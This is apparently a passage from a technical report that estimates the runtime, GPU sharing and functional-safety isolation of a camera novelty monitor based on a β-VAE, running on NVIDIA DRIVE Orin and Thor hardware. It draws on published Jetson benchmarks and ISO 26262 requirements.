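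Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Pagoda*, measured the limits of a Jetson AGX Orin, a development board with a close relative of the DRIVE chip. In 32-bit arithmetic it reached 14.7 trillion operations per second, about a third of the 42 trillion they derived from NVIDIA's ratings. Memory bandwidth came much closer to its rating, at 164 of 205 GB/s. GPU software processes channels in blocks of 64 or 128, and they found that small layers that do not fill these blocks added 38% unnecessary arithmetic to MobileNet, a small image classifier.

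Launching operations on the GPU also takes time. The CPU normally launches each one separately, so the GPU may finish a small operation and have to wait for the next. *HERON* (2026) describes a robot-arm planner whose network took 576 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin in 16-bit arithmetic. Merging operations and launching them as one recorded sequence cut this to 146 ms without a measurable loss of accuracy. Switching to 8 bits then saved only another 31 ms and more than doubled the average error.

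For very small networks, this overhead sets a minimum run time. In *Normalise or condition?* (2026), small speech-recognition networks took 1.2 to 1.5 ms each on a Jetson Orin NX, and 8-bit arithmetic did not make them faster. If a tiny image encoder had the same minimum, eight separate runs would take 10 to 12 ms, about a third of the frame period. The 29-pixel β-VAE would then still take a noticeable share of GPU time, even though it needs 62 times less arithmetic.

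Measured times for a network of similar size give a better estimate for the full encoder. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports times for YOLOv5n, a small object detector, on a Jetson AGX Orin before and after pruning. The standard YOLOv5n needs about 4.5 billion operations per image and the pruned version about half as many, close to the β-VAE encoder's 2.3 billion. Halving the operations shortened the 16-bit time by only 7% and did not shorten the best 8-bit GPU time.

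The table compares estimates of the time that the encoder would need on Orin.

| Basis of the estimate | One image | Eight images | Share of a 33.3 ms frame period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official peak of the GPU | 0.014 ms | 0.11 ms | 0.3% |
| Measured memory bandwidth | 0.34 ms | 2.7 ms | 8% |
| Pruned YOLOv5n, 8-bit on the GPU | 2.67 ms | 21.4 ms | 64% |
| Pruned YOLOv5n, 8-bit on the DLA | 2.06 ms | 16.5 ms | 49% of the DLA |

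The 64% figure is probably too high, because YOLOv5n has many more layers than the encoder and the board was running in its 30 W mode. The 8% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the launch overhead. The result also depends on how engineers convert the network. The pruned detector took 3.91 ms in one of the two 8-bit formats that Park and colleagues tried, 40% longer than in 16 bits.

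Preparing the images adds more time. In the complete sign-recognition program, resizing an image took 2.9 ms, longer than the detector's 2.06 ms on the DLA. The whole program took 9.7 ms per frame and processed 94 frames per second, enough for only three cameras. Much of it ran in Python on the CPU, so it could be made faster. The monitor could also reuse a small image that the perception software has already produced.

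The monitor may also have to wait for the perception network. If that network runs first and uses 25 ms of GPU time in every frame period, 8.3 ms remain. At 2.67 ms per image, the monitor could check three cameras in that time, and the third result would arrive 33 ms after the frame. On these assumptions, one Orin GPU could not check all eight cameras on every frame.

### Batching the cameras or checking them in turn

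A monitor can send all eight images to the GPU as one batch, so that it reads the weights and launches each operation only once. *GTR* reports 571 images per second on Thor with batches of eight, which take 14 ms each. Eight separate runs would take at least 18 ms, but they could deliver the first camera's result after little more than 2 ms, while a batch delivers all eight results at the end.

Batching can reduce throughput. With images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, Thor processed more images per second one at a time than in batches of eight, probably because memory traffic was already the limit. A batch of eight also cannot start until all eight images are available, so if the cameras capture them at different times, the earliest image has to wait for the last. A long batch can also delay an urgent perception task if the scheduler cannot interrupt the batch.

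If the monitor checks each camera separately, a single program should handle all of them. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that on a Jetson Orin Nano, increasing the batch size only slightly lengthened each run, whereas adding processes increased the time they spent launching GPU work and waiting for the CPU.

Checking only one camera in each frame period would reduce the monitor's GPU time to 2.67 ms, or 8% of the GPU's time, but each camera would be checked only on every eighth frame. Including the 25 ms wait for perception, the longest delay for any one camera would be 294 ms, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 8.2 m.

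Rain and dusk affect most cameras, so the next camera in the rotation could raise the alarm within 61 ms. An obstacle may appear only in the front camera. Giving that camera every second turn would cut its longest delay to 94 ms, or 2.6 m of travel, but the other seven would have delays of up to about half a second.

More cameras also mean more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1% per image, checking all 240 images each second would produce 2.4 false alarms per second.

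### Measured times on Orin and Thor

None of these recent studies timed an image VAE on Orin or Thor. The nearest autoencoder result comes from *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026), which uses a Jetson AGX Xavier, the generation before Orin. The autoencoder checks signals from train doors, which contain far less data than a camera frame, so much of its execution time is probably overhead.

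| Network | Hardware | One run | Eight runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-signal autoencoder | Jetson AGX Xavier | 5.0 ms (slowest 8.9 ms) | 40 ms |
| PixOOD, images 640 pixels wide | Jetson AGX Orin | 13.3 ms | 107 ms |
| PixOOD, images 896 pixels wide | Jetson AGX Orin | 28.2 ms | 225 ms |
| GTR, various sizes and tasks | DRIVE AGX Thor | 2.3–8.8 ms | 18–70 ms |

PixOOD is the only road-anomaly detector in the table, and it is not generative. The times exclude loading and normalising the image. At the smaller size, eight cameras would need more than three Orin boards. De Martino and colleagues measured 0.44 J of GPU energy per image, so the GPU would draw about 106 W at 240 images per second. That is more than the 100 W Ditty gives for an entire liquid-cooled DRIVE Orin.

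Larger images take longer to process but can improve detection. PixOOD's average precision on railway scenes with artificial obstacles was 39.5% at 640 pixels and 46.8% at 896.

Generative driving planners suggest how slow a large diffusion monitor might be. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) timed two planners on an Orin board mounted in a vehicle. Both use flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and also turn noise into an output over several steps. One planner took 1.71 s per run and the other 5.11 s. A method that drafts some of the steps in advance cut these times to 0.87 s and 3.73 s. Even in 0.87 s, a car at 100 km/h travels 24 m. These planners do much more than score an image, so a compact diffusion monitor could be considerably faster.

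Thor's speedup over Orin can be smaller than the ratio of their official peaks. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) timed π0.5, a robot-control model that also generates its output from noise. One run took 310 ms on a Jetson Orin and 127 ms on a Jetson Thor. Thor was 2.4 times as fast, although its official 8-bit peak is about four times Orin's.

Producing several outputs in one batch added little time, as it did for EnDfuser's trajectories. A batch of five took 362 ms on Orin and 150 ms on Thor, 16% to 18% longer than a single output. The paper's text gives a smaller increase for Orin than its table does.

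### How much networks slow each other down

*PairSight* (2026) measured how much individual network operations slow down when two networks run simultaneously on one GPU, each on its own cores. Operations limited by arithmetic hardly slowed down, while some limited by memory took more than twice as long. The slowdown also depended on the other program, so a monitor's slowdown beside one perception network may not predict its slowdown beside another. The β-VAE encoder performs only about 42 arithmetic operations per byte, so it is probably among the more vulnerable networks.

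*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) reports a milder effect for small networks. Four copies of ResNet18, a small image classifier, ran on a Jetson AGX Orin without interference because they left part of the GPU idle. Copies of ConvNeXt-Large, a much larger network, did interfere with each other. They interfered less when they shared the GPU through MPS or through Green Contexts, a newer feature that limits each program to its own group of cores. A large perception network would probably leave less idle capacity than three copies of ResNet18.

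Power limits can also cause interference. On the smaller Orin Nano, running two networks together brought the board close to its 20 W limit, and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum. Running the programs on separate cores could not prevent this because the cores share a power supply. Missed deadlines fell drastically on the AGX Orin, which has a higher power limit, with the same number of cores per program. Engineers should therefore measure a monitor's running time at the vehicle's highest operating temperature, with every other program running.

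### What the deep-learning accelerator can run

Orin's DLA runs neural networks separately from the GPU, so a monitor on it could run at the same time as the perception network. But the DLA can't run every network in full. According to Prashanthi and colleagues, the GPU has to run the unsupported parts. Those parts of the monitor would still compete with perception for the GPU. The Edge TPU had a similar limitation, but the CPU ran its unsupported layers.

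Park and colleagues ran whole detectors on the DLA in 8-bit arithmetic. Their networks use convolutions, additions, concatenations, upsampling, max-pooling and piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. A VAE decoder that upsamples its images and then applies convolutions uses the same kinds of layers, so it would probably run on the DLA too. Their networks do not include the max-unpooling layers that caused problems on the Edge TPU, and engineers would have to test transposed convolutions separately.

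Small design choices can greatly affect speed and accuracy on this accelerator. With its original smooth activation function, SiLU, the detector ran 2.8 times slower on the DLA and lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy. Another detector lost 5.6 points until Park and colleagues kept its outputs in 16 bits. A β-VAE encoder should probably output its means and variances in 16 bits too.

For the pruned YOLOv5n, the DLA was faster than the GPU and used 8.3 mJ per image above idle, compared with 12.1 mJ for the best 8-bit GPU version. At 240 images per second, the DLA would draw 2.0 W above idle and the GPU 2.9 W.

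This option may not be available after Orin, since NVIDIA's 2025 overview of DRIVE Thor lists no DLA. The overview does list an optical-flow accelerator, which could remove the main bottleneck in Feng and colleagues' 8-bit flow monitor, but the encoders would still need the GPU.

### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. Freedom from interference means that a failure in one part of a system cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. The standard covers three ways software failures can spread: through timing, memory and the exchange of information.

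All three apply to a monitor that shares a processor with the perception network:

- A long monitor run can make perception late, or a busy junction can leave the monitor without processor time.
- A faulty program can overwrite the other's weights or images.
- A lost or outdated score can look like the absence of an alarm. Each score therefore needs a frame number and a time, and the vehicle should treat a missing score as a fault.

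Independence is a stricter requirement because it also rules out common causes that make both parts fail, which can include a shared power supply or a shared encoder. It matters if engineers want to meet a strict safety requirement by splitting it between perception and the monitor. Failures of working perception software in unfamiliar scenes fall mainly under a separate standard, ISO 21448, because an unfamiliar scene is not itself a malfunction as ISO 26262 defines it.

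Partitioning the GPU with Green Contexts addresses only part of the problem, because they reserve cores but not memory bandwidth. Running on four of the Orin Nano's eight core groups, ResNet18 processed up to 70 images per second without missing a deadline. A monitor of similar speed could cover two cameras at 30 frames per second. Reserving four of the AGX Orin's 16 core groups would take a quarter of the GPU's cores away from perception, even when the monitor was idle.

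Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's cores and memory resources in hardware. In tests on an A100 data-centre card, Martín and colleagues found it gave the strongest isolation, although a large network still missed some deadlines at high load. NVIDIA offers MIG on Jetson Thor and on IGX Thor, an industrial version, but its overview of DRIVE Thor does not mention MIG, so a carmaker would have to confirm that the automotive software supports it.

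A separate safety processor can make the final decision. NVIDIA's overview of DRIVE Orin lists a "safety island" with four pairs of Cortex-R52 cores, designed for ASIL D. The two cores in each pair run the same instructions, so the hardware can detect an error when their results differ. These cores are almost certainly too slow to run the encoder for eight cameras, but they could compute the latent score from the encoder's few outputs, check that each result is recent, and trigger the fallback if results stop arriving.

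This arrangement would not detect every wrong result from the GPU. The safety processor could regularly send the encoder a stored test image and check that the score matches the expected value, which would reveal many lasting faults. NVIDIA states that Orin and Thor support applications up to ASIL D, but that does not mean every neural network running on them meets that rating.

Running the monitor on its own Orin would separate it most clearly from perception, because the two would not share a GPU or memory. Ditty describes systems with up to four connected Orins. But a second Orin would add 50 to 60 W when air-cooled, and both chips might still depend on the same cameras and power supply.

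### Use in production vehicles

In NVIDIA's documents and the research on generative novelty monitors, no manufacturer says it runs one in production vehicles. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because NVIDIA's documents describe hardware and carmakers publish few details of their software.
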